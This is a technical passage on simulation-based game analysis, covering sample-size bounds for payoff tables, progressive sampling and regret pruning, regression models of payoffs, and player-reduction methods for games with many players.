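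The number of runs needed per profile grows only with the logarithm of the number of payoffs in the table. Moving from 4 payoffs to the 1,512 of the supply chain market multiplies the runs per profile by about 2.2, although it also adds hundreds of profiles. Reducing the error increases the number of runs far more. Determining whether the three-bidder auction has a second equilibrium at 0.5 would require an error below 0.05, even if the estimated gap of 0.1 is exactly right. The payoffs there have a range of at least 51.5, since a bidder can earn nothing and the highest average is 51.5. With 18 payoffs, the formula then gives at least 3.5 million runs per profile, about 350 times as many as Wellman and colleagues made.

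When simulations take a lot of computing time, the bound can be useless. The reduced supply chain game of Jordan and colleagues has a table of 126 payoffs, and with 28 runs per profile the bound guarantees only that each error is below 39% of the payoff range.

### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the worst case, in which every run returns either the lowest or the highest possible payoff and each is equally likely. The variance is then c²/4, or 0.0625 in the auction. The noisiest entry there is the payoff at (0.5, 0.5), whose variance is only 0.0347. Bennett's inequality makes use of the variance v, and a common simplified form of it is

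$$P\bigl(|\hat u-u|\ge\epsilon\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\epsilon^2}{2v+\tfrac{2}{3}c\,\epsilon}\right)$$

The same two steps as before, setting the right-hand side to δ/K and solving, give

$$m=2\ln\!\frac{2K}{\delta}\left(\frac{v}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{c}{3\epsilon}\right)$$

For the auction this is 10.15 × (384.7 + 17.5), or about 4,080 runs per profile instead of 7,030. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which depends on the variance. The range affects only the second term, which allows for rare extreme payoffs and matters less as ε shrinks. A normal approximation with the same correction would give about 2,400 runs, but it has no guarantee for any particular number of runs. Analysts often know the range only roughly, and overestimating it adds far fewer runs under Bennett's inequality than under Hoeffding's, where doubling c quadruples the runs.

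In practice the analyst does not know the variance either. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, estimate the largest variance in the table from the same runs, add a margin for the error in that estimate, and use the result in Bennett's inequality. Cousins and colleagues later tightened the bound and applied it to each payoff's own variance. With the variance unknown, their formula requires at most about 5,700 runs per profile for the auction. This is still fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires, but the reduction is less than half of what it would be if the variance were known.

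How much it helps to use the variance depends on the game. Wellman and colleagues compared the bounds in four auctions with three bidders and six bidding strategies, which differed only in how the bidders' values were distributed. Bennett's inequality required far fewer runs than Hoeffding's when payoffs varied little from run to run, and up to a small constant factor more when they varied a lot. In the 2020 experiments by Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, the variance-based margin was smaller in all ten classes of game tested, but the noise in those games was mild compared with the range of payoffs.

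Another approach bounds the whole table in one step, without a correction for the number of entries. It uses a quantity called the Rademacher average. The analyst uses the same m random draws for every profile, multiplies all the payoffs from each draw by +1 or −1 according to a coin toss, and averages the results for each entry. The largest of these averages, ignoring signs, shows how far chance alone can move some entry of this particular table. With R for that number, every payoff is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

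$$2R+3c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the truth. If the entries rise and fall together, R is hardly larger than it would be for a single entry, and the bound has no term that grows with K. The constants are large, however. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues calculate that even if R were zero, the table would need about 50 million payoffs before this bound could beat Hoeffding's at 90% confidence. At 95% the same calculation gives about 13 billion. For tables that an analyst fills by simulating each profile, the method is mostly of theoretical interest.

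### Stopping early on some profiles

Global sampling, the procedure that the formulas above describe, gives every profile the same number of runs, but some profiles need fewer. In the auction, Bennett's inequality requires 4,080 runs at (0.5, 0.5) but only about 1,580 at (0.7, 0.7), where the bidders' payoffs vary much less. Progressive sampling is designed to find such profiles without knowing the variances in advance. It makes the runs in batches, recalculates the margins of error after each batch, and prunes the profiles that need no more data, meaning that it stops running them.

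Cousins and colleagues use one pruning rule that stops running a profile when the margins of all its payoffs have fallen below the target error. The finished table is still a uniform approximation, so the 2ε and 4ε guarantees still hold. They also show that in some games any method that estimates every payoff to within ε needs as many runs as theirs, apart from constant factors and terms that grow very slowly.

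The other rule is for analysts who want only the equilibria. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues stop estimating a player's payoff at a profile once the player's estimated regret there exceeds twice the current margin, because the true regret must then be above zero and the profile cannot be a pure-strategy equilibrium. Mixed equilibria need a stricter test, because a player may regret a choice at one profile and still want to use it some of the time. In that case the algorithm drops only strategies that some other strategy beats by more than twice the margin whatever the other players do.

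Regret pruning would save no runs in the 2-by-2 auction. The bidder at 0.7 in (0.7, 0.5) has clear regret early on, but the simulator has to keep running that profile because the other bidder's payoff there is needed to rule out (0.7, 0.7) as an equilibrium. The regret of 0.019 at (0.7, 0.7) exceeds twice the margin only when the margin drops below 0.0095, and the analyst has finished by then.

Each look at the data is another chance for a margin to fail, so the analyst has to divide δ among the batches. Cousins and colleagues let the total number of runs grow by 10% from batch to batch. In the auction, that schedule would have 39 batches, and the logarithm in their formula would rise from 5.5 to 9.1, so a profile would need about 1.7 times as many runs. If the total doubled each time, there would be only six batches and the factor would be 1.3, but the last batch could bring the total to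 almost twice the number needed.

### Experiments on pruning

Areyan Viqueira and colleagues tested pruning on games from GAMUT, a program that generates many kinds of standard games. They scaled the true payoffs to between −10 and 10, and simulated noise by adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each one. For each type and size of game, they drew 30 games and ran every algorithm ten times on each. They used global sampling with Hoeffding's inequality to set the number of runs needed for a given error. They then ran progressive sampling, with the pruning rule for mixed equilibria, in batches of a quarter, a half, one and two times that number.

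The results for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, show how much the size of the table matters. The last two columns give the runs that progressive sampling used as a percentage of those that global sampling used, for a target error of 0.125:

| Strategies per player | Payoffs in the table | With Hoeffding margins | With variance-based margins |
|---|---|---|---|
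| 5 | 50 | 174% | 165% |
| 10 | 200 | 106% | 95% |
| 20 | 800 | 71% | 60% |
| 30 | 1,800 | 60% | 49% |

Progressive sampling also ended with smaller errors, about 0.08 with Hoeffding margins and less than 0.005 with variance-based ones, because the surviving profiles received more runs than under global sampling. The two margins differ this much because the test noise, between −0.5 and 0.5, had a variance of only 0.08, while the payoff range of 21 would allow a variance of 110. Few real simulators have so little noise relative to their payoff range.

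In some games, there is little to prune. In Grab the Dollar, two players each choose when to grab a prize. The first to grab it gets it, but it tears if both grab at once. Many combinations of times lead to the same payoffs, so few strategies are clearly worse than others, and the doubling schedule did not reduce the number of runs.

Cousins and colleagues tested how the spread of variances affects their algorithm. They generated zero-sum games with 80 strategies per player (6,400 profiles) and set a target error of 0.2 with a payoff range of 22. When most payoffs had little noise, with an average variance of about 5% of the maximum, the algorithm pruned most profiles early and needed far fewer runs. When the average was about 84% of the maximum, pruning had much less effect.

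In a second experiment they compared their progressive sampling algorithm with global sampling on congestion games, where players choose among facilities that become less attractive as more players use them. The games had three players and 343 profiles, with moderate noise in most payoffs and high noise in a few. Progressive sampling needed fewer runs, even when global sampling was given the largest variance in advance. But it needed more random draws, because the repeated checks increased the number of draws required for the noisiest profiles. Global sampling is therefore better when draws are more expensive than runs, as when an analyst pays for market research to learn bidders' values and can reuse each set of values in every profile.

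### An error in the regret-pruning guarantee

Areyan Viqueira and colleagues stated that regret pruning preserves the full 2ε and 4ε theorem, but Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022) found a counterexample in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*. Player A chooses between two strategies worth 2 and 1, player B has only one strategy, and the target error ε is 0.2. After an early batch, the estimates are 2.40 and 1.45, both within the margin of 0.45. They differ by 0.95, more than twice the margin, so the algorithm stops estimating the worse strategy and leaves it at 1.45. Later batches bring the better strategy's estimate to 1.80, within 0.2 of the truth. In the finished table, the worse strategy's regret is 0.35, less than 2ε, so it passes as an approximate equilibrium. Its true regret is 1, more than 4ε, even though every margin held.

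A weaker guarantee still holds. Every true pure equilibrium is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the pruned table, and every exact pure equilibrium of the pruned table is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game. The second part helps only if the pruned table has an exact pure equilibrium and the analyst can find it. Mishra and colleagues restore the original guarantee for pure equilibria by pruning only when the estimated regret exceeds three times the target error plus the current margin. In the counterexample that threshold is 1.05, so the worse strategy would not have been pruned.

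They also designed a rule for mixed equilibria that compares each payoff's own margin with a lower limit on the player's regret. Its guarantee is slightly looser, because a profile with regret γ in the empirical game has a true regret of at most 2ε + 1.5γ instead of 2ε + γ. On zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player and small target errors, this rule used over 40% fewer runs than the rule of Cousins and colleagues, and the best rule for pure equilibria used over 50% fewer. Regret pruning with a single margin for the whole table did worse than the rule of Cousins and colleagues, which ignores regret, so most of the benefit of regret pruning depends on giving each payoff its own margin.

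Wellman and colleagues compared the two kinds of pruning on auctions with three bidders, four goods and six bidding strategies. As they lowered the target error from 10 to 1, regret pruning accounted for a growing share of the savings. The number of runs needed to drop a clearly bad profile doesn't depend on the target, but a profile that has to reach the target needs more runs as the target gets smaller.

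### Spurious equilibria at realistic numbers of runs

Wellman and colleagues also tested how the number of runs affects spurious equilibria. They generated 100 random versions of the sequential auction, with three bidders, four goods, and the fractions 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives 27 ordered profiles. After 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs per profile, they listed the empirical game's approximate equilibria, using a tolerance based on the estimated variance. Separate estimates from 10,000 runs stood in for the true payoffs. The lists contained many spurious equilibria at 100 runs, and the number fell steadily up to 1,000. Part of this decline occurs because the tolerance also shrinks with more runs, and a wide tolerance accepts almost any profile. The experiment mainly shows how long a list the analyst must accept to avoid missing a true equilibrium.

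The structure of the game also affects how quickly the list of ε-Nash equilibria shortens as ε falls. Cousins and colleagues generated 100 games from each of eight GAMUT classes, with 300 to 350 profiles per game, and counted the pure profiles that were ε-Nash equilibria at each value of ε. In random zero-sum games the number fell gradually, so each improvement in accuracy removed some spurious equilibria. In Grab the Dollar it dropped all at once at a threshold. Below that threshold only true equilibria remained, so further runs would not have shortened the list.

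There is good evidence that the bounds are too cautious. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues drew 200 congestion games and 200 games with random payoffs, each with three players, and checked whether the theorem's two inclusions held for pure equilibria. They then repeated the check with the calculated error cut to as little as half its value. The inclusions still held in nearly every case, except when they halved the error and required more than 85% confidence. Cutting the error to 62.5% of its value would normally take about 2.6 times as many runs, so the number of runs given by the formula was at least that many times what these games needed.

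In a small example by Wellman and colleagues, the difference is much larger. They estimated a two-bidder auction with two strategies from only 20 runs per profile. Bennett's inequality gave an error of 5.63, so the theorem guaranteed only that the equilibrium of the empirical game had a true regret below 11.3. The game was simple enough to solve exactly, and the true regret was 0.01. An analyst without the exact solution can get a sharper figure than the theorem's by resampling the runs to estimate the regret of that one profile, but with a weaker guarantee.

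## Regression: fitting a payoff function over profiles

The error bounds for a whole payoff table cover only the profiles the analyst has run. Regression also estimates payoffs for the rest by fitting one function to all the runs.

The data are pairs (s, v), where s is a pure profile and v is the payoff a player received in a run of it, or the average over several runs. Each v is a noisy draw whose expected value is the true payoff u(s). The analyst chooses a set U of candidate functions, such as all quadratics, and usually picks the one with the smallest sum of squared errors:

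$$\hat u=\arg\min_{f\in U}\sum_{k}\bigl(v_k-f(s_k)\bigr)^2$$

When the players are interchangeable, the same payoff function of a player's own strategy and the others' strategies applies to all of them, so each run of a five-player profile gives five data points. Wellman and colleagues credit Vorobeychik, Wellman and Singh's 2007 study with the first use of regression to learn payoff functions from simulation data.

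The simplest version is interpolation, which needs hardly any fitting. Wellman and colleagues start with a payoff table for a three-bidder auction with the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as strategies. They add a fourth strategy, 0.4, by averaging the entries for 0.3 and 0.5. Against two bidders at 0.3, the estimated payoff for 0.4 is (51.5 + 44.2)/2 = 47.85, compared with an average of 50.48 over 10,000 simulations of that profile. For a bidder at 0.3 who faces one opponent at 0.3 and one at 0.4, interpolation gives 48.1 and simulation gives 47.2.

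The profile at 0.3 remains an equilibrium, because a bidder there earns 51.5, but its advantage over 0.4 is about 1.0, not 3.65. Interpolation of this kind also can never make a new strategy look better than both its neighbours, because an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. In the two-bidder auction, against an opponent at 0.5, the fractions 0.3 and 0.7 earn 0.140 and 0.124. Interpolation gives 0.132 for the fraction 0.5, which actually earns 0.167 and is the best reply. To find such a strategy between the data points, the analyst needs a curved function.

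### What counts as a good fit

Vorobeychik and colleagues fit their functions to payoffs but judge them by solving the fitted game and measuring the solution's regret in the true game. A fit can have large payoff errors and still give the right equilibrium. If the fitted function adds 10 to every payoff against an opponent playing 0.7, the equilibria do not change, because all of the bidder's options improve by the same amount. Yet an error of 0.02 in the payoff for bidding 0.5 against 0.7 is enough to produce the spurious equilibrium at (0.7, 0.7).

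The errors that matter are those in the payoffs against the equilibrium strategies of the other players. Let σ̂ be an equilibrium of the fitted game, and let e(r) be the amount by which the fitted game overstates player i's payoff from playing r while the others follow σ̂. No switch looks profitable in the fitted game, so any true gain must come from the errors:

$$\epsilon_i(\hat\sigma)\le e(\hat\sigma_i)-\min_r e(r)$$

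Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, prove this for games with two players. Each e(r) is an average of errors in the table, weighted by how often the opponent plays each strategy in equilibrium, so errors against strategies the opponent never plays do not affect it. In three synthetic games, their bounds were four to six times tighter than the usual bound of twice the largest error in the table. But the analyst does not know the equilibrium before fitting, which is one reason squared error over all the data remains the usual fitting criterion.

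### Quadratic models and their equilibria

The simplest curve with a peak is a quadratic. Write s for a player's own strategy and φ for a summary of what the others play, which in a two-player game is just the opponent's strategy. The general quadratic is

$$\hat u(s,\phi)=a_2s^2+a_1s+b_2\phi^2+b_1\phi+c\,s\phi+d$$

The term csφ lets the best choice of s depend on what the other players do. The model is called separable when c = 0 and non-separable otherwise.

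The equilibrium follows from a little calculus. A player treats φ as given and looks for the point where the slope in s is zero, so 2a₂s + a₁ + cφ = 0. The best reply is therefore

$$s=-\frac{a_1+c\,\phi}{2a_2}$$

if a₂ is negative and the result lies within the allowed range. If a₂ is positive, the curve opens upwards and the best reply is one end of the range. In a symmetric equilibrium of an m-player game where φ is the sum of the others' strategies, φ equals (m − 1)s, which gives

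$$s=-\frac{a_1}{2a_2+(m-1)c}$$

When c is zero, the best reply is −a₁/(2a₂) whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. Any payoff function that adds up one term per player, quadratic or not, also gives a dominant strategy, because only a player's own term changes when they switch from s to r. Balder (1995), in *Remarks on Nash equilibria for games with additively coupled payoffs*, states that a profile is an equilibrium of such a game exactly when each player maximises their own term. A separable model therefore has a dominant strategy whatever the data, which affect only which strategy it is. If bidders in the runs do better by bidding more against higher bidders, the fit averages that pattern away.

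An advantage of a separable polynomial is that it always has a pure equilibrium on a closed interval, whereas a non-separable one may have none. When a fitted polynomial had none, Vorobeychik and colleagues drew a symmetric profile at random and used its regret to score the model.

To compare these forms, suppose the analyst knows the exact payoffs of the two-bidder auction for the fractions 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The resulting payoff table has symmetric pure equilibria at 0.3 and 0.6, with true regrets of 0.013 and 0.006. The analyst can fit three quadratics to the same nine payoffs: the separable one, the full one, and the version Vorobeychik and colleagues used in their experiments, which keeps csφ but drops b₁ and b₂.

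| Model | Root-mean-square payoff error | Equilibrium fraction | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 0.025 | 0.42 | 0.0016 |
| With csφ, without b₁ and b₂ | 0.037 | 0.45 | 0.0007 |
| All terms | 0.009 | 0.30 | 0.012 |

In this example, the models that fit the nine payoffs better have worse equilibria. The full quadratic has one interaction coefficient, so its best reply rises at the same rate over the whole range, while the true best reply stops rising once the opponent's fraction reaches 0.5. The model with the smallest regret gets the interaction wrong. It has no separate term for the harm that a higher-bidding opponent does, so the interaction term absorbs it and c comes out negative, which implies that bidders should bid less against higher bidders. Other training strategies could rank the models differently, but the example shows that a low squared error does not guarantee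 a low regret.

### Local averages and kernels

Vorobeychik and colleagues also tried models that do not assume one shape for the whole function. A locally weighted average predicts the payoff at a profile by averaging all the data, with more weight on nearby profiles. Locally weighted quadratic regression fits a fresh quadratic for every prediction, using the same weights. In both, a data point at distance d from the profile gets the weight

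$$w=e^{-d^2}$$

These weights fall off slowly with distance when strategies lie between 0 and 1. A data point half the range away still counts 78% as much as one at the profile itself. When we apply the locally weighted average to the nine auction payoffs above, the low payoffs at 0.9 pull down the predictions for every fraction near them. The predicted payoff then falls steadily as a bidder's own fraction rises, whatever the opponent does, so the predicted equilibrium is to bid nothing. Its true regret is 0.25, since a bidder who bids slightly above zero wins every time. Narrower weights would help but would need more closely spaced data. This problem did not arise in the study's auction because the study used the local methods only on a larger scheduling game.

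The last type of model, support vector regression, predicts payoffs with a sum of smooth bumps centred on training profiles, each multiplied by a coefficient. Here the bumps have the shape exp(−2‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two profiles. The fitting procedure ignores errors below a set tolerance and penalises large coefficients, which keeps the function smooth.

None of these functions has a convenient formula for its equilibrium. Vorobeychik and colleagues therefore chose a grid of ten strategies, filled in a payoff table from the fitted function and ran replicator dynamics on the table. They used the result after a fixed number of iterations, whether or not the process had converged. This procedure generally gives mixed equilibria, unlike the polynomial models, which give pure ones.

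### Summarising the other players

In a five-player game, a player's payoff depends on their own strategy and those of the four other players. If the game is symmetric, the model has to predict the same payoff however those four strategies are ordered. Vorobeychik and colleagues compared three summaries of the others' strategies: their sum, their sum together with their sum of squares, and all four sorted by size.

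A simpler summary of the opponents' strategies requires fewer coefficients but loses information. Four opponents at 0.9 have the same sum, 3.6, as two at 0.8 and two at 1. Their sums of squares differ slightly, at 3.24 and 3.28, so including the sum of squares lets the model account for how spread out the strategies are. For a separable quadratic, the three summaries require 5, 7 and 11 coefficients. The choice should matter least for separable models, because the other players' terms affect the equilibrium only through the estimates of a₁ and a₂.

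### Results in the first-price auction

The first tests used the two-bidder auction. For each N, Vorobeychik and colleagues drew N fractions at random between 0 and 1, computed the true payoffs of all N² profiles, fitted each polynomial and found its equilibrium. They repeated this 200 times and averaged the regret. The benchmark, which they called "sample best", was an equilibrium of the N-by-N payoff table itself.

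Both quadratics had lower average regret than the table whenever N was below 20. The true payoff has one formula when a player's fraction is below the opponent's and another when it is above, but its graph is smooth enough for a quadratic to fit closely. Polynomials of degree three and four did worse than the quadratics, which the study attributes to overfitting. Since these data had no noise, the extra flexibility presumably caused errors between the sampled fractions.

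The table catches up because a larger sample is more likely to include a fraction close to the equilibrium. The closest of five random fractions is on average 0.083 away from 0.5, and the closest of twenty is 0.024 away. Sampling more strategies does not remove the error that comes from a quadratic having the wrong shape. The auction is also an easy case for regression, as Vorobeychik and colleagues acknowledge, because a low-degree polynomial suits it.

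The noise test used five randomly drawn fractions and added normally distributed noise with variance 1/k² to each of the 25 payoffs, for values of k up to 30. When the variance was 1, every method did extremely badly, with the non-separable quadratic and the table roughly tied for best. As the noise decreased, the cubic remained poor, but the quadratics improved much more than the table did, and the non-separable quadratic was the best method in most cases.

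Regression's advantage grew here as the noise fell, although pooling the data might be expected to help most when they are noisiest. The nine-payoff example suggests why. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every payoff, the coefficient a₂ of the separable quadratic has a standard error of 7.9 and a noise-free value of −0.48, so its estimate is almost as likely to be positive as negative. If it is positive, the model's recommended bid is either zero or one's full value, with true regrets of 0.25 and 0.083 respectively.

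That noise, with a variance of 1, is also far stronger than the auction's own. A single run of (0.5, 0.5) returns a payoff with a variance of 0.0347, about 29 times smaller. The least noisy setting, k = 30, corresponds to averaging about 31 runs of that profile. An analyst with any reasonable number of runs would therefore face noise near or below the lowest level tested, where the quadratics did best.

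### Results in the scheduling game

The harder test was a game with no known solution, in which five agents bid in simultaneous ascending auctions for time slots they need to complete a job. Each agent privately knows its job's length and the value of finishing by each deadline. A basic strategy chooses the most profitable set of slots at current prices. The study's strategies add one parameter s, called sunk awareness. An agent currently winning a slot at price β counts the slot's cost as sβ when it reconsiders its bids. At s = 1 the agent treats the slot like any other, and at s = 0 it treats the money as already spent. The best value of s depends on what the other agents do, because a rival may still outbid the agent and release it from its commitment.

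With s restricted to the 21 values 0, 0.05, ..., 1, the game has 53,130 distinct profiles. Vorobeychik and colleagues simulated all of them and treated the averages as the true payoffs.

The first comparison used the data that Reeves and co-authors had analysed earlier, 300,000 runs of each profile of the five strategies from 0.8 to 1. Direct estimation gave a payoff table on which replicator dynamics found a mixed equilibrium. Separable and non-separable quadratics, fitted to the same data, gave the same pure equilibrium:

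| Method | Equilibrium | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Separable quadratic | 0.876 | 0.0027 |
| Non-separable quadratic | 0.876 | 0.0027 |
| Payoff table | 0.85 with probability 0.94, 0.90 with probability 0.06 | 0.0238 |

The average strategy in the table's equilibrium is 0.853, close to 0.876, but its regret is about nine times as high. Since 0.876 is not one of the 21 values, Vorobeychik and colleagues measured its regret with additional runs in which one agent deviated to each of those values.

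This comparison involves a single training set, and a larger trial gives a more mixed picture. The researchers added 2.2 million runs of every profile, about 117 billion in total, and drew 100 training sets, each containing all the profiles of between five and ten strategies. Simulating each recommended strategy afresh would have been expensive, so they replaced it by a mixture of the two nearest grid strategies, s′ and s″, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the recommendation. For 0.876, that means 0.85 with probability 0.48 and 0.90 with probability 0.52. Write α for the probability of s′, and U(r, j) for the payoff of strategy r when j of the other four agents play s′ and the rest play s″. The estimated regret is then

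$$\max_{r}\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{4}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{4-j}\bigl[U(r,j)-\alpha U(s',j)-(1-\alpha)U(s'',j)\bigr]$$

The mixture can have higher regret than the strategy derived from the regression. In the two-bidder auction, an even mixture of 0.475 and 0.525 has a regret of 0.0008, while 0.5 has none.

On this measure, both quadratics did considerably better than the best pure profile in the training data when the training set was small. How the other players were summarised made little difference. Among the methods that give mixed equilibria, the locally weighted average did best at most training set sizes. Support vector regression beat the payoff table at all six sizes, and locally weighted quadratic regression beat it at four.

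The payoff table did much better here than in the first comparison. Its mixed equilibria had average regrets below 0.007 at every size, while the quadratics averaged between 0.007 and 0.012. Vorobeychik and colleagues decline to compare the two groups, because a mixture over many strategies may have a lower regret only because it smooths out noise in the data. Even so, the quadratics' ninefold advantage in the first comparison seems specific to that training set. The comparisons within each group are better evidence for regression.

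These trials used the same runs for training and evaluation, so they could not show whether noise misled a method. Further trials used the original 300,000 runs per profile for training and all 2.5 million for evaluation. The two sets overlap, but the shared runs make up only 12% of the evaluation data. The quadratics kept their advantage over the best sampled profile, and a cubic beat them on the larger training sets. Support vector regression was now the best of the mixed methods at almost every training-set size. It also worked better with the sum and sum of squares than with the four sorted strategies, which was the only clear benefit of summarising that the study found.

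The regret of the local methods rose and fell irregularly as the training sets grew, and Vorobeychik and colleagues wrote in the first version of the study, in 2005, that they could not explain it. They pointed out that a better fit does not have to produce a better equilibrium. They also noticed that the best sampled profile had lower regret on average when they considered only profiles in which all five agents play the same strategy. Selection may be one reason. Ten strategies give 2,002 distinct profiles, of which only ten are symmetric, and searching all 2,002 for the smallest estimated regret will tend to pick a profile whose most profitable deviation happens to be missing from the training data.

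### Choosing a model by its estimated regret

If regret is the right measure of a fitted game, it may also be a good way to choose between models. Vorobeychik and colleagues tested this in the two-bidder auction with noisy payoffs for 25 profiles. They fitted several low-degree polynomials and chose one by each of three criteria. The first was the smallest mean squared error on separate test data. The second was the smallest regret at the model's equilibrium, measured against the strategies in the training and test data, which required extra noisy samples at the equilibrium. The third was the smallest estimate of that regret from existing data, using the mixture of neighbouring strategies.

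Choosing by squared error gave the lowest true regret on average, both when the noise varied and when the number of strategies varied. The rule that used neighbouring strategies tended to beat the one that took extra samples.

The nine auction payoffs show one weakness of estimated regret. The three quadratics had equilibria at 0.30, 0.42 and 0.45, and the only deviations in the data are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. In each case, none of these earns more than staying at the equilibrium, so the estimated regret is zero for all three models, although their true regrets differ by a factor of more than fifteen. Squared error would choose the wrong model here, but it uses every payoff in the data, while estimated regret is the largest of a few comparisons. Wellman and colleagues report that Jordan and Wellman (2009) also chose models by prediction, using cross-validation, for example to decide whether two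 strategies are similar enough to merge their data.

### Fitting the regret function itself

The analyst can also fit a function to the regrets of the sampled profiles, without fitting a payoff function. The profile with the lowest fitted regret then serves as the approximate equilibrium. The analyst can compute each sampled profile's regret only against the deviations in the data.

Vorobeychik and colleagues tried fitting regret in the auction, using separable quadratics. Without noise, this did somewhat better than fitting payoffs. Fitting payoffs generally did better with noise of variance 1 or 0.0625, and the two methods were about equal at a variance of 0.01. This makes sense because regret is the largest of several noisy differences, and noise tends to have increased the largest one.

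More surprisingly, regrets computed only from the sampled deviations were a better regression target than the true regrets. Vorobeychik and colleagues suggest that this may be an accident of their model and setup. They also suggest that the best deviation among all fractions may change abruptly from profile to profile, and that limiting the set of deviations may smooth the function and make it easier to fit. They found some evidence for smoothing but drew no general conclusion.

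### Strategies that are not numbers

All these models need strategies in numerical form. A bidding fraction is already a number, but many empirical games compare programs with no common parameter. Lanier and colleagues study one such game, in network defence, where each strategy is a trained policy for an attacker or a defender. They present every policy with the same fixed set of situations and describe it by the mean and standard deviation of its actions. An ensemble of small neural networks then predicts the payoffs of pairs that nobody has simulated, and the spread of the networks' predictions for a pair indicates how uncertain its payoffs are. The finished table combines direct estimation with regression, using simulated payoffs where they exist and predicted ones elsewhere.

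Two policies that act alike in the test situations may earn very different payoffs in the full simulation, and a model given only their descriptions cannot tell them apart. Lanier and colleagues prove that any rule for choosing runs that relies only on the descriptions and past payoffs can miss the decisive entry. Their method therefore uses a small share of its runs on randomly chosen pairs and the rest on pairs that the likely equilibria use often and whose predicted payoffs are uncertain. At the same simulation budget, its equilibria had lower regret in the synthetic games than those of three established methods. The prediction model accounted for 62% of the improvement over random sampling, and the rule for choosing runs accounted for the other 38%.

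## Games with many players

Most games with more than a handful of players have too many strategy profiles for a complete payoff table to be practical. In an extreme case from 2005, Wellman and colleagues wanted to choose among 35 strategies for the eight-player travel game of the Trading Agent Competition. Each run took about ten minutes and each profile needed about 12 runs, so a full table would have taken 236 million hours.

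Analysts of games with many players usually assume that payoffs change smoothly, so that a player among 100 earns nearly the same whether 36 or 37 of the others choose a given strategy. The assumption can fail, for example when a project collapses because one more contributor leaves. Where it holds, the analyst can either simulate a few well-spaced profiles and treat them as a smaller game, or fit a payoff function to simulations of many profiles.

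### Three ways to shrink a game

Hierarchical reduction replaces the full game with a smaller one in which each player chooses a strategy for an equal share of the real players. The simulations still include all the real players, so every entry in the smaller game's payoff table is a direct estimate. In the travel game, this reduces the number of distinct profiles from 118 million to 73,815 with four players, and to 630 with two.

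The weakness of hierarchical reduction is that the reduced game contains no information about one real player switching alone. Take a first-price auction with nine bidders, who may bid 0.85 or 0.9 of their values. If all nine bid 0.9, each earns 0.0100 on average. A single bidder who switches to 0.85 earns 0.0095, so the profile is an equilibrium. In a three-player reduction, each player stands for three bidders, who have to switch together. Each then earns 0.0106, because they also bid less against one another, so the profile is not an equilibrium of the reduced game.

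A reduced game can also have an equilibrium that the full game lacks. *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (Wiedenbeck and Wellman, 2012) describes a game in which agents pay to create links in a network that benefits everyone. In the reduced game, a whole group stops paying together, which may make the network collapse, so it can be an equilibrium for everyone to pay. In the full game, a single agent could stop paying and still benefit from the network.

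Twins reduction, which Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer proposed in 2008, avoids both errors by using a two-player game in which each player controls one real player and treats the other as representing everyone else. Deviation-preserving reduction, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman introduced, extends this to a reduced game with any number of players p. Each player still controls one real player, and treats each of the p − 1 opponents as representing an equal share of the other N − 1 real players.

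Suppose we reduce the nine-bidder auction to three players, two of whom choose 0.85 and one 0.9. Twins reduction has no such profile, so the last row shows its nearest equivalent, with one player on each fraction:

| Reduction | Real profile that gives the payoff of 0.85 | Real profile that gives the payoff of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 6 at 0.85, 3 at 0.9 | 6 at 0.85, 3 at 0.9 |
| Deviation-preserving | 5 at 0.85, 4 at 0.9 | 8 at 0.85, 1 at 0.9 |
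| Twins | 1 at 0.85, 8 at 0.9 | 8 at 0.85, 1 at 0.9 |

In the deviation-preserving row, a bidder at 0.85 faces one opponent at 0.85 and one at 0.9. Each opponent represents four real bidders, so counting the bidder itself, there are five at 0.85 and four at 0.9. The bidder at 0.9 faces two opponents at 0.85, which represent eight real bidders.

Twins reduction and deviation-preserving reduction keep every pure symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which all players choose the same pure strategy, and add no false ones. The profile in which everybody plays s is an equilibrium if no strategy r earns more than s against N − 1 players who all play s. In both reductions, opponents who all play s represent exactly N − 1 players in the full game, so the comparison uses the same payoffs as in the full game. Hierarchical reduction compares s with r when N/p players switch at once, so it does not test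 whether a single player would gain by switching.

Wellman and colleagues derived how far off the hierarchical answer is in the first-price auction. When the n bidders may use any fraction, the symmetric equilibrium of the p-player reduction is

$$\frac{n(p-1)}{p+n(p-1)}$$

and the true one is (n − 1)/n. For four bidders reduced to two players, this gives 2/3 instead of 3/4. The error is small in terms of payoffs: 2/3 has a regret of 0.0017 in the four-bidder auction. The equilibrium of an actual two-bidder auction, 1/2, has a regret of 0.0167 there. Twins reduction would find 3/4 exactly.

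None of the three methods preserves mixed equilibria in general. Suppose 25 players each choose one of two strategies by a fair coin toss. The number of a player's 24 opponents who choose the first strategy has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. In a five-player deviation-preserving reduction, each of four opponents stands for six real players, so the number changes in steps of six. Its mean is still 12, but its standard deviation is 6. If payoffs are linear in this number, only the mean matters and the reduction is exact for mixed profiles. If payoffs are nonlinear, the reduction is generally inexact because it gives too much weight to lopsided profiles.

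### Tests of player reduction

Deviation-preserving reduction needs more simulation than hierarchical reduction with the same number of players, because the payoffs in one row come from different profiles of the full game. A fair comparison is between reductions that require simulating the same number of profiles. In a game with 12 players and six strategies, which has 6,188 distinct profiles, a three-player deviation-preserving reduction and a four-player hierarchical reduction both require simulating 126.

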